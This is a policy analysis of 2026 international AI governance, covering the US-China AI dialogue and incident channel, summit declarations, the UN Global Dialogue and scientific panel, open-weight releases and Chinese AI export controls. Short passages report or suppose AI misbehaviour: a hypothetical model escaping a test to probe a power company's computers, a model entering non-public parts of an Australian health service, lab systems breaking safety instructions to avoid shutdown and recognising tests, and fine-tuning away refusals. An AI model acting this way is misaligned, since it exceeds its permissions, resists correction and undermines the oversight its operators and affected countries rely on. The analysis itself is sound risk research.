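The American and Chinese governments control most of what happens at the frontier of AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, when the Chinese side protested against American restrictions on its AI industry, and that November Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration revived the dialogue at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where both sides agreed to new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who argued that such talks would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. That is a reason for Washington to take part, but it would not encourage Chinese officials to speak frankly.

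The talks took place among trade officials. On 20 September, China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, met the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. The last line of Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". China's commerce ministry later described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent proposed at the meeting that each country alert the other to AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately accept the proposal, and chip export controls were not on the agenda, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

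It accepted within a week. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, which are nearly identical apart from the name. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said it would "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House expected the next exchange "by" November and the State Council "in" November.

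Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese text kept using "AI". Trump uses his term for the whole technology, not only for machines far more capable than people, so the two names probably cover the same subject.

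Both governments included benefits as well as risks in the dialogue, and on 28 September Beijing called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Bessent emphasized risk. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations in November that the dialogue should protect both countries, prevent misunderstandings and allow either side to warn the other promptly of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

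#### What the incident channel would do

Neither government has defined a reportable incident, named the officials who would staff the channel or set out what the recipient of a warning should do. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* compared the arrangement with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He argued that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

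Suppose an American company's model breaks out of a test and starts probing the computers of a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States. A call explaining that the model was acting without orders might prevent retaliation, but only if somebody in Washington knew about the escape, had authority to admit it and expected to be believed. A hostile government could also make the same call to hide a deliberate attack. The governments would therefore need rules on evidence to make a telephone line useful, and setting up the line would be the easier task.

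Incidents below that level are more likely and harder to classify. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A bilateral channel between China and the United States might never carry news of such an incident, although Australia, as the affected country, would have wanted it most.

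Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could delay even these. A small step such as sharing examples of past failures would at least help the two sides agree on what counts as an incident.

#### Did the November exchange happen?

On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date. Bessent expected the session to cover checks on advanced systems before release, human authority over consequential decisions, and the incident alerts. Of these, China's public summary mentioned only the incident channel. Pre-release checks are an odd request from an administration that had just disclaimed any mandatory scheme of its own. The request would make more sense if Bessent meant a voluntary practice that both countries encouraged, or hoped to learn what China's assessments involve.

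Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account attributes no remark about AI to Trump and does not mention the new dialogue. It is unclear whether officials also held the promised November session. Either government could count the leaders' conversation as that session, but it would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists.

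The most specific result came only from Bessent, the treasury secretary, who told CNBC the day after the summit that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the commitment narrowed as he spoke, from "any military decisions" to a promise that no "major military operation" would start without a human. The narrower version would permit a great deal of automated fighting. Xi's published remark about human control did not mention armed forces, and neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

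Bessent did not think the agreement would soften the rivalry. In the same interview, he described an American technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. The leaders' next opportunity to discuss AI is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

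#### Third countries in the talks

No public account of the bilateral track explicitly mentions development or access for other countries. The word "benefits" could cover them, and short official summaries leave out most of the discussion. But Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen mentioned only safety risks and human control, four months after the speech in Shanghai that put capacity building near the centre of China's offer. If Beijing had pressed Trump on behalf of the Global South, it would have had strong reason to say so.

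The choice of officials may explain some of this. China's foreign ministry runs the capacity-building workshops and the UN diplomacy, whereas He Lifeng and the commerce ministry handle the bilateral trade talks with Bessent. China also has a tactical reason not to raise development in those talks. Washington is unlikely to pay for data centres in Africa at China's request, so raising the subject would take up time and gain nothing. China seems to rank the two subjects by audience, talking mostly about development with a hundred governments and about safety with the United States.

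That is hard to hold against China, since the United States does much the same. It talks about growth and exports with the partners it hopes to supply, and about incidents and military control with China, the rival that could harm it. Only the EU has written a strong view of frontier risk into binding rules for its market, and only Britain has proposed raising the subject at a meeting that will include China, the United States and several large developing countries.

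| Government | Asks for | Offers | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Equal access to AI, human control, coordination on safety risks, a central role for the UN | Training places, cooperation centres, open models, shared evaluation work, an incident channel with Washington | Security arguments that it considers overstretched; it has accepted no limits on its own frontier developers |
| United States | Adoption of AI and secure supply chains among partners; incident alerts and pre-release checks as topics with China | American AI exports, small grants under Pax Silica, a bilateral dialogue | Global regulation of AI; mandatory licensing at home |
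| European Union | An independent scientific baseline and no race to the bottom | Binding duties for the most powerful models sold in its market | Leaving those models to voluntary promises, although it has delayed its rules for high-risk uses |
| United Kingdom | Human control, disclosure of incidents and independent checks, through a G20 compact in 2027 | State testing of frontier models and a forum that includes China and the United States | Nothing outright; it has put international principles ahead of a binding law of its own |

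## Has the development agenda displaced catastrophic risk in international AI talks?

Since 2024, documents from AI summits have given less attention to catastrophic risk and more to access, skills and growth, but the second trend did not necessarily cause the first. The order of events suggests that China's campaign for capacity building contributed less to this shift than decisions in Washington and the host capitals.

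### Seven meetings compared

None of the seven documents below is binding, and they differ in authority. Governments endorsed the Global Digital Compact and the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The chairs of the Geneva and Shanghai meetings wrote their own summaries, and the governments that attended did not necessarily agree with what the summaries say.

| Meeting and backers | Catastrophic or loss-of-control risk | What states undertook on risk | What states undertook on capacity |
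|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023: 28 countries and the EU | Names both | To build a shared scientific understanding and adopt policies suited to the risks | Nothing specific; they welcomed policies that could help developing countries |
| Seoul, May 2024: ministers from 27 countries and the EU, without China | Names both, as "severe risks" | To develop proposals for risk thresholds before the next summit | To promote AI education and digital literacy |
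| Global Digital Compact, September 2024: UN members | Neither; general language on risk and human oversight | To create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | To support partnerships and consider voluntary funding |
| Paris, February 2025: about 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | Neither | To keep working on transparency and threats to reliable information | To reduce digital divides and support AI in the public interest |
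| New Delhi, February 2026: almost 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Neither | To share tools for trustworthy AI voluntarily | To widen access under a voluntary charter and share successful uses |
| Geneva, July 2026: co-chairs' summary; 163 countries attended | Neither appears among its four areas of convergence | Nothing specific; the co-chairs saw a need for compatible approaches | Nothing specific; the co-chairs called sustained investment essential |
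| Shanghai, July 2026: chair's statement | Human control and "systemic risks", but not catastrophic harm | Nothing binding; the chair called for monitoring, emergency response and guardrails on frontier models | Nothing binding; the chair called for projects under resolution 78/311 |

The Seoul summit came closest to setting a limit. The ministers gave examples of severe risk, including models that help someone make a chemical or biological weapon and models that evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves. They promised that by the summit in France they would have proposals on thresholds, meaning the level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous without extra safeguards. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), separately promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they chose themselves. A Chinese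 delegation attended the ministers' session, but China did not sign their statement.

The Paris summit set no risk thresholds. The signatories of its statement praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, noted the companies' promises and gave most of their attention to access, jobs and energy use. Britain refused to sign, saying the statement was too vague on global governance and did too little on national security. The United States did not sign either, but its complaint was nearly the opposite. Its vice-president, JD Vance, had told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

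The summit's development strand had a more tangible result, a public-private partnership called Current AI. At the closing session in Geneva, Current AI's chief executive announced an open chatbot that combines a Swiss model, Finnish computing power and Indian data, according to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*).

India was the first developing country to host a summit in the series, and it renamed the event the AI Impact Summit. Safe and trusted AI was one of the organisers' seven themes, alongside others such as skills, science and access to computing resources. Companies promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. These measures are useful, particularly for countries whose languages developers neglect, but they would not stop the release of a dangerous model. The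 declaration required so little that both the United States and China could endorse it.

The Shanghai statement of July 2026 is an exception. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) reproduces all fifteen points. Point 8 warns that frontier AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and calls on leading companies to "advance R&D with prudence". Point 9 says AI agents need clear limits on their decisions and some way to trace their actions. Capacity building is point 13, although the introduction also gives it prominence. China's meeting therefore produced more explicit language on frontier models than Paris or New Delhi did, though only as a request to companies.

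### The consultation before Geneva

In a consultation the UN ran before its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups chose safety. The co-chairs, Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, invited written views in a letter of 18 March 2026, according to the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). More than 1,500 submissions arrived. The organisers announced the result on the opening day in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

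The press release gives no percentages or number of responding governments. The questions appear in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission by the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition that campaigns for the Global South. One question asked respondents to select up to four of seven themes from General Assembly resolution 79/325, which set up the Dialogue. Respondents did not have to rank their choices. "First" therefore probably means that more governments selected capacity building than any other theme, and many of them may also have selected safety.

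The form asked for priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", so a ministry with nobody able to test a frontier model could reasonably select capacity building even if its minister worried about loss of control. None of the seven themes mentioned catastrophic risk. The nearest was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which is so broad that the other groups' preference for it doesn't show that they were thinking about pandemics or loss of control.

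The respondents were self-selected, not a representative sample. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share. Even if every UN member had sent one submission, governments would have made up only about an eighth of the total. Developing countries are also a large majority of UN members, so a simple count of governments would probably favour capacity building even without Chinese lobbying.

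The Global Digital Justice Forum selected both safety and capacity building. It wanted mandatory risk assessments before companies deploy high-risk systems and public money for a network of AI research centres, which it compared to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Some campaigners in developing countries evidently see no conflict between safety and capacity building, and want stricter safety rules than many governments do.

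The consultation seems to have had little influence on the order of the agenda. The General Assembly's list of topics began with safe, secure and trustworthy AI, followed by capacity gaps. The co-chairs grouped the topics into four clusters, ordered as opportunities, capacity, safety and human rights, according to the United Nations page on the themes. IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that they had already proposed clusters on opportunities and capacity in a draft note while they were still calling for submissions. Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, criticise this order because it rests on the assumption that more access to AI is good in itself.

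### What the Co-Chairs reported

At the opening on 6 July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres tried to combine development and safety. He called AI a possible "great equalizer of the 21st century" but wanted thorough testing first, according to UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance*. A separate session on safety the next morning lasted almost three hours.

Little of this reached the conclusions. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies, sets out the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging:

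- AI holds great promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them requires sustained investment and cooperation.
- Governments and companies must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to bring different approaches together.

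The second area is entirely about capacity, and the first partly so. Testing before release, loss of control and weapons appear in none of the four. A coalition of civil society groups had asked the chairs for red lines, including a ban on AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. But the co-chairs could list as convergence only what most delegations would recognise as their own view, so a subject can be absent because delegations disagreed about it or because few of them raised it.

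Tammsaar's closing speech addressed risk more strongly than the list did. He told delegates that AI's abilities were advancing faster than anyone could verify and govern them, and that many countries could not test or audit these systems. He said the safety session had discussed a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards. He also passed on a challenge to return in 2027 with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments".

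Developing countries also gained little in Geneva, where capacity building was discussed more than catastrophic risk but received almost no new money. At the press conference, a Swiss journalist asked Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, when the proposed Global Fund on AI would operate and how large it would be. She replied that work would continue until the next Dialogue and that she could not yet talk about numbers (United Nations, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, press conference transcript). UN officials also presented a directory of their AI projects, in which only 87 of 623 initiatives involved more than one UN body.

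### The scientific panel's first report

The UN's scientific panel gave catastrophic risk far more prominence than the delegates did. Its 40 members come from every region, including two from China and two from the United States, and serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that the gap between fast-improving abilities and weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The report covers both misuse, with novices using AI for cyberattacks or biotechnology, and loss of control over autonomous systems that people cannot reliably restrain.

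The panel's evidence on control comes largely from laboratories, where AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Researchers set up such tests to look for bad behaviour, so the results show what can happen but are weaker evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. The panel is also concerned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which weakens the main method of finding dangerous abilities. It notes that developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, which could speed up progress and make control harder.

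On capacity, the members cite a UN trade agency's finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. They also point out that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

That last finding connects capacity building and frontier risk better than any summit text has. A country that cannot test a model depends on what the developer chooses to disclose. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. The panel gives the hypothetical example of an East African fraud that uses mobile money and a local language, which standard safeguards might miss. To build capacity, the panel suggests national and regional safety institutes, and postings that give regulators technical experience. These would cost much less than a data centre and would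 help with ordinary fraud as well as catastrophic misuse.

The report is a consensus document, and it states that no member has to endorse every point. The members had no mandate to recommend policies, so they did not rank catastrophic risk against development. Governments received the report before they met in Geneva and could use whichever parts suited them. Judging by the four areas of convergence, they mostly used the part on capacity building.

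### Why the emphasis changed

The change in American policy can't explain why the Global Digital Compact doesn't mention catastrophic harm, because UN members adopted it in September 2024, while the Biden administration still supported work on frontier safety. A text that has to satisfy every UN member tends towards general language, and most members want help with development. China probably had its greatest effect by encouraging governments to treat the UN as the main place to discuss AI, though it was not alone in this. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution that created the panel and the Dialogue.

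The change at the summits came later and more abruptly. Ministers in Seoul had agreed to propose risk thresholds by the Paris summit, but a new American administration took office three weeks before it opened. Most leading AI developers are based in the United States, so thresholds without American support would have bound few of them. A year later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, rejected global governance of AI outright.

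France and India had their own reasons to shift their summits away from catastrophic risk. France wanted investment in European AI and called its meeting an "Action" summit. India wanted to show that AI could serve a large, poor population. Neither needed Beijing to persuade it, and India has been wary of Chinese leadership on AI. Hosts control the invitations, the themes and the first draft, which gives them considerable influence over the summit's non-binding document.

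The G7 offers a useful comparison because China is not a member. When its leaders met at Évian in France in June 2026, their talks on AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure, incident sharing and the protection of children, according to Tanner and colleagues. Their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme under which developers report how they manage risk, although the group had updated it only a month earlier. If Chinese pressure were the main reason frontier risk now gets less attention, the subject should have been more prominent at the G7. The comparison is imperfect because France hosted both the Paris and Évian summits.

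China did not join the Seoul statement, the strongest of the statements on risk. Its absence may have made strong language easier to agree on, or Beijing may have disliked a process run by Western governments and their allies. The Shanghai statement, which China wrote itself, supports the second explanation because it calls for guardrails on frontier models.

#### Work outside the summits

Work on frontier risk also moved to smaller and more technical settings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) continued the series of scientific reports that began at Bletchley, drawing on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Officials in California and New York have worked on a common definition of an AI incident, and California's law requires public reporting on four categories of risk. American and British officials test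 models, and the United States and China have agreed on a channel for warning each other of incidents.

Some developers now hold back models that exceed their own risk thresholds, roughly as they promised at Seoul. This is probably the most direct restraint on dangerous models in most countries. The United Nations panel objects that the developers set these thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them.

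Some smaller states accept this division of labour. In Geneva, Romania's delegate called for restraint "where the stakes are the gravest" and welcomed talks between the leading AI powers. But the panel considers developing countries especially vulnerable to misuse because they have fewer means to protect themselves. The move to smaller meetings has kept frontier risk under discussion but excluded many of the people it could affect.

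### Do states need the development agenda to join?

Many diplomats argue that development and catastrophic risk do not compete, because most governments will accept rules on risk only if the same process takes their development concerns seriously. Ambassadors from Kenya and South Korea and a British deputy ambassador co-hosted a meeting on this theme in New York on 5 February 2026. The United Nations Foundation's summary of the discussion, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), records governments' message that they "do not want to choose between innovation and safety" and concludes that AI governance must advance alongside capacity building.

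Attendance gives the argument some support. Twenty-seven countries and the EU backed Seoul's statement on severe risk, while 163 countries came to Geneva. Guterres had told the co-chairs that, until recently, more than 100 countries had no involvement in AI discussions. An absent government cannot agree to report incidents or test what it buys, and officials with little time and money are more willing to travel to a meeting that promises them something.

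Countries also need some capacity before they adopt incident reporting rules, because reporting works only if someone in the ministry can recognise an incident. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested a modest package for 2027 that Chatham House calls achievable. It includes shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. Small countries would gain skills from it, and countries with frontier developers would learn about failures elsewhere. Countries would not have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

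But discussing countries' need for data centres at summits has not yet led any government to accept a limit on frontier AI. The New Delhi summit, which gave development the most attention of any in the series, produced weaker language on risk than the Seoul summit. The development agenda may bring governments to summits where nobody then asks them for commitments. Aneja and Gupta call for measures including mandatory disclosure by frontier companies and enforceable red lines. They argue that the UN should help regulators with practical tools, such as incident reporting and standards for government purchasing.

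The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will test the argument better than Geneva could, because delegations will have to negotiate wording they are willing to endorse. Member states will decide on "common understandings", which the Co-Chairs' Summary and the scientific panel's work are meant to inform. One of the new co-chairs is Jihoon Cha, the ambassador of South Korea, which hosted the 2024 summit where participants promised risk thresholds. The other is Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, which is unlikely to train a frontier model but has as much reason as any country to want a warning when one goes wrong.

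## Does spreading AI capability weaken controls on catastrophic risk?

Diplomats can agree on weak language about risk without making anyone less safe. What governments and companies send abroad affects safety more directly. Capacity building includes both a storm-warning system for a national weather service and a downloadable model that can find weaknesses in a bank's software, so whether it weakens controls on catastrophic risk depends on what they send.

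An AI catastrophe would need someone able to cause it, such as a group that misuses a powerful model or a company that loses control of one. The table gives judgments on whether each part of capacity building creates more such actors, removes a means of stopping them, or makes AI safer. These judgments are about the help on offer in 2026, and a stronger model or a bigger data centre would change some of them.

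| Part of capacity building | Does it add actors able to cause catastrophe? | Does it remove a means of control? | Does it improve safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and literacy | Hardly any | No | A little, as officials and users learn to spot errors and fraud |
| Applications such as weather warning | No | No | It protects people from storms and disease, with no effect on frontier risk |
| Local data and languages | No, apart from sensitive data such as research on dangerous pathogens | No | Yes, because developers can test safeguards in more languages |
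| Compute | Few today, more if very large clusters spread | Partly, because the seller loses sight of the chips | Only if the host government supervises the data centre |
| Open-weight models | Possibly many, once a released model has dangerous abilities | Yes, permanently | Somewhat, because defenders and researchers can study and adapt them |
| Frontier know-how | Yes, in countries that also have the compute | Yes, because nobody can take knowledge back | Little, unless the know-how concerns safety |
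| Evaluation and incident response | Very few | No, it adds one | Yes |

### Who could train a frontier model

Training a frontier model takes a very large cluster of chips, and very few countries have one. The United Nations scientific panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15 per cent, and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, compared with 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from those in all other countries.

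Most aid creates no new frontier developers, because a country won't join the leaders by sending officials to a course in Beijing or adopting MAZU, the Chinese weather-warning system. At the launch of the panel's report, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users" (UN News, *‘The science is here’*, 2026). The danger of AI causing such harm on its own depends, for now, mostly on companies in the United States and China. Malicious users could be anywhere, so the spread of finished models matters more than the spread of training.

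The compute figure counts clusters by location, so a cluster in the Gulf counts towards the rest of the world even if an American company uses it. It covers only clusters that researchers know about. It is also a poor guide to who can run a model, which takes far less computing power than training one. Training itself takes less computing power as methods improve, so the concentration of compute delays new entrants but does not shut them out. An ability that needed a giant cluster in one year may need a modest one a few years later.

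The panel itself mentions a possible exception. It thinks AI development has become such a large undertaking that coalitions of countries may have to pool their data, money, computing power and talent. If such a coalition succeeded, it would be a new frontier developer, justified as capacity building. It might also be easier to supervise than a private company, if the governments that paid for it wrote safety conditions into its charter.

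### The easy cases

Ordinary AI applications are narrow and fail in familiar ways. The panel's best example is in India, where AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The screening worked because an existing network of clinics could treat the patients it identified. A badly run version would miss sick people, which is serious, but nobody could turn it into a weapon.

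Better data in local languages mostly improves safety. Safeguards are weaker in languages with little training data, so a developer who wants them to work in Hausa needs Hausa text and Hausa-speaking testers. Fraudsters will also get more fluent systems, though they can already pay someone to translate.

Detailed research on dangerous pathogens could help train a model with skills useful to a weapons programme. China seems to share this worry, at least about biology. In October 2026 it proposed to ban exports of certain technology involving disease-causing microbes, which a commerce ministry spokesperson justified on biosecurity grounds. A health project that shares clinic records and one that shares pathogen research therefore need separate rules, even if one ministry runs both.

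### Compute and know-how

Data centres are the easiest part of AI to police because they are large, use a great deal of electricity and contain chips from a few suppliers. Whoever sells the chips can refuse to supply more and can stop servicing those already sold. This control weakens as chips spread, because a buyer may resell them or rent them by the hour to a company that Washington or Beijing has barred.

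The panel argues that wider access to compute would reduce "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support". That would help countries that fear losing their cloud service in a trade dispute, but it would also make it harder for a supplier to stop a dangerous project by cutting off its compute. A government without its own chips has little reason to trust that a foreign supplier would use this power only for safety.

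AI aid at its present scale does little to weaken controls on catastrophic risk. A cluster that serves universities and hospitals in Zambia could not train a frontier model, and the host government gains some control because it can require the operator to identify customers and report unusually large jobs. The seller could keep some control too by making such a rule a condition of the sale. This reasoning does not extend to a very large cluster, where the host's ability to supervise matters more than the buyer's income.

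Neither power is offering frontier know-how, the methods that turn large numbers of chips into a leading model. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), Chinese officials discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. Some know-how spreads anyway through published papers, and the panel notes that access to existing frontier models increasingly helps developers build the next ones.

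If know-how did spread to countries with plenty of compute, each new developer would be another that could lose control of a system and that any agreement on limits would have to cover. On the other hand, the panel warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", and someone who fears that most may prefer five frontier countries to two. But more developers would make it harder for all of them to slow down together, which seems to matter more if loss of control is the greater danger.

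### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Development and control of catastrophic risk conflict most sharply over open-weight release. Users download the model's weights to their own machines and pass them on. If the developer later finds a dangerous ability, it can delete the original and publish a safer version, but the old copies keep working. The developer has no list of who holds those copies and cannot see what the holders do with them.

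Users can also remove the safeguards. A developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, but a user can fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further, until it stops refusing. The panel rates developers' ability to prevent misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models, which users reach only through the company's servers, and "almost none" for open-weight models.

In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users worldwide. No one could have done this if the models' weights had already been public.

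For a government in Nairobi or Jakarta, the best argument for open weights is that the producer cannot revoke access and sensitive data can stay in the country. The panel calls this a sovereignty advantage. Hospitals can depend on such a model, but a developer cannot guarantee them permanent access while keeping the power to cut off criminals.

#### What a safety test could show

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and reported that they complied with malicious requests far more often than American models when testers used a common jailbreak. The finding is a weak guide to Chinese models in late 2026, because the tested models are now more than a year old and the testers work for a government that wants other countries to buy American AI.

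Even a good score on refusals would offer limited reassurance about an open-weight model, because an attacker would use a version with the refusals removed. A more useful test measures what the model can do after a skilled person has tried to remove its safeguards. Somebody has to run that test before release, while the result can still affect the decision to publish the weights. A model that could help design a pathogen should probably stay on the developer's servers even if it refuses perfectly, whereas poor refusals in a model with no dangerous skills are only an embarrassment.

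Such tests matter more as Chinese models improve. The Straits Times reported in July 2026 that a model from Z.ai, which publishes the weights of some of its systems, came close to the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. Kendra Schaefer, writing in DigiChina's forum, noted speculation that Chinese companies will soon have to stop releasing their models openly, because training has become so expensive that they need the revenue and because more powerful models are riskier to release.

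### What Britain's cyber agency reported

The best recent evidence of harm concerns cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency's explanation is that attackers have combined software that security professionals built to test defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). (An API lets programs use a company's model, and these resellers offer stolen or unauthorised access to closed models.) The combination works quickly, searches exhaustively and costs little to run on many targets at once.

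This is some evidence that open models help criminals, but it is easy to read too much into it:

- The agency blamed open models and resold access together, and did not estimate the share of each. Closed models leak too.
- It did not single out Chinese models.
- It said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

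In July, a security specialist quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) said that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models demanded considerable expertise and computing power. The NCSC's November account suggests that this obstacle is shrinking, but two statements from people with different views of the problem do not establish a trend. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate but that attacks had not yet risen comparably.

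This amounts to many ordinary crimes made easier to commit, rather than a catastrophe. An earlier NCSC assessment judged that capable open models probably make it easier to build tools for defence as well as attack. A company that finds its software vulnerable can fix it, often before anyone attacks, whereas developing a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months at best. So the case for withholding weights is stronger for a model with dangerous biological skills than for one that finds software flaws, even if the second is doing more damage today.

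The risk of releasing an open model also depends on what it adds. If criminals can already get the same help from older open models, another release adds little risk and gives poor countries a useful tool. This argument supports most open releases so far. It fails when a model can do something no earlier open model could, and whoever releases that model first decides for every other country that the capability will be openly available.

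### China's own restrictions

The Straits Times reported that in June and early July China's commerce ministry led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both closed and open. The limits might apply only to future models. Legal experts at a roundtable in May had suggested three tiers: developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China.

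On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries formally proposed adding 23 AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, to the country's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. Until the revised list takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the technologies on it.

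The spokesperson gave safety reasons for the restrictions. Technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code would be banned outright, because terrorists or other non-state groups could use it against power systems or government networks. AI-assisted searching for software vulnerabilities would need a licence. The spokesperson also spoke of preventing loss of control and improper diffusion, which is close to how Western officials describe frontier risk.

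Other parts of the draft seem meant to protect Chinese assets. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that companies could not export large models trained on China's "core data", and would face restrictions on models trained on "important data", whatever their size, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Even a small, harmless model could therefore be restricted. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the proposal as a move to limit transfers of tools that China considers vital to its security and its competition with Washington. Rebecca Arcesati had asked in July whether restrictions would come from fear of unsafe models or fear of losing know-how, and the October draft suggests that they come from both.

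Oddly, a company would qualify for near-automatic permission to publish the weights of a model on the restricted list, but would normally need a licence to install the same model on a foreign customer's own machines. The spokesperson described near-automatic permission as exporting almost as soon as the company reports. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and customers' use of the model over the internet would not be controlled.

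As a safety measure, this is partly sensible. Developers can monitor users who access a model over the internet and cut them off, so such access deserves light treatment. Developers lose that ability when they release a model openly, so open release should face the most scrutiny, yet it gets almost as little as internet access. The outright ban on malicious-code technology would cover the worst case only if officials count a general model with strong hacking skills as that technology, and the spokesperson's examples don't make clear whether they would.

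Registration does not fill the gap, because the form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the price, but not safety test results. Companies registered quickly. On 23 October, a week after the announcement, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered several models for open release and overseas licensing, including some it had yet to publish, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The state-linked account said that DeepSeek had registered too.

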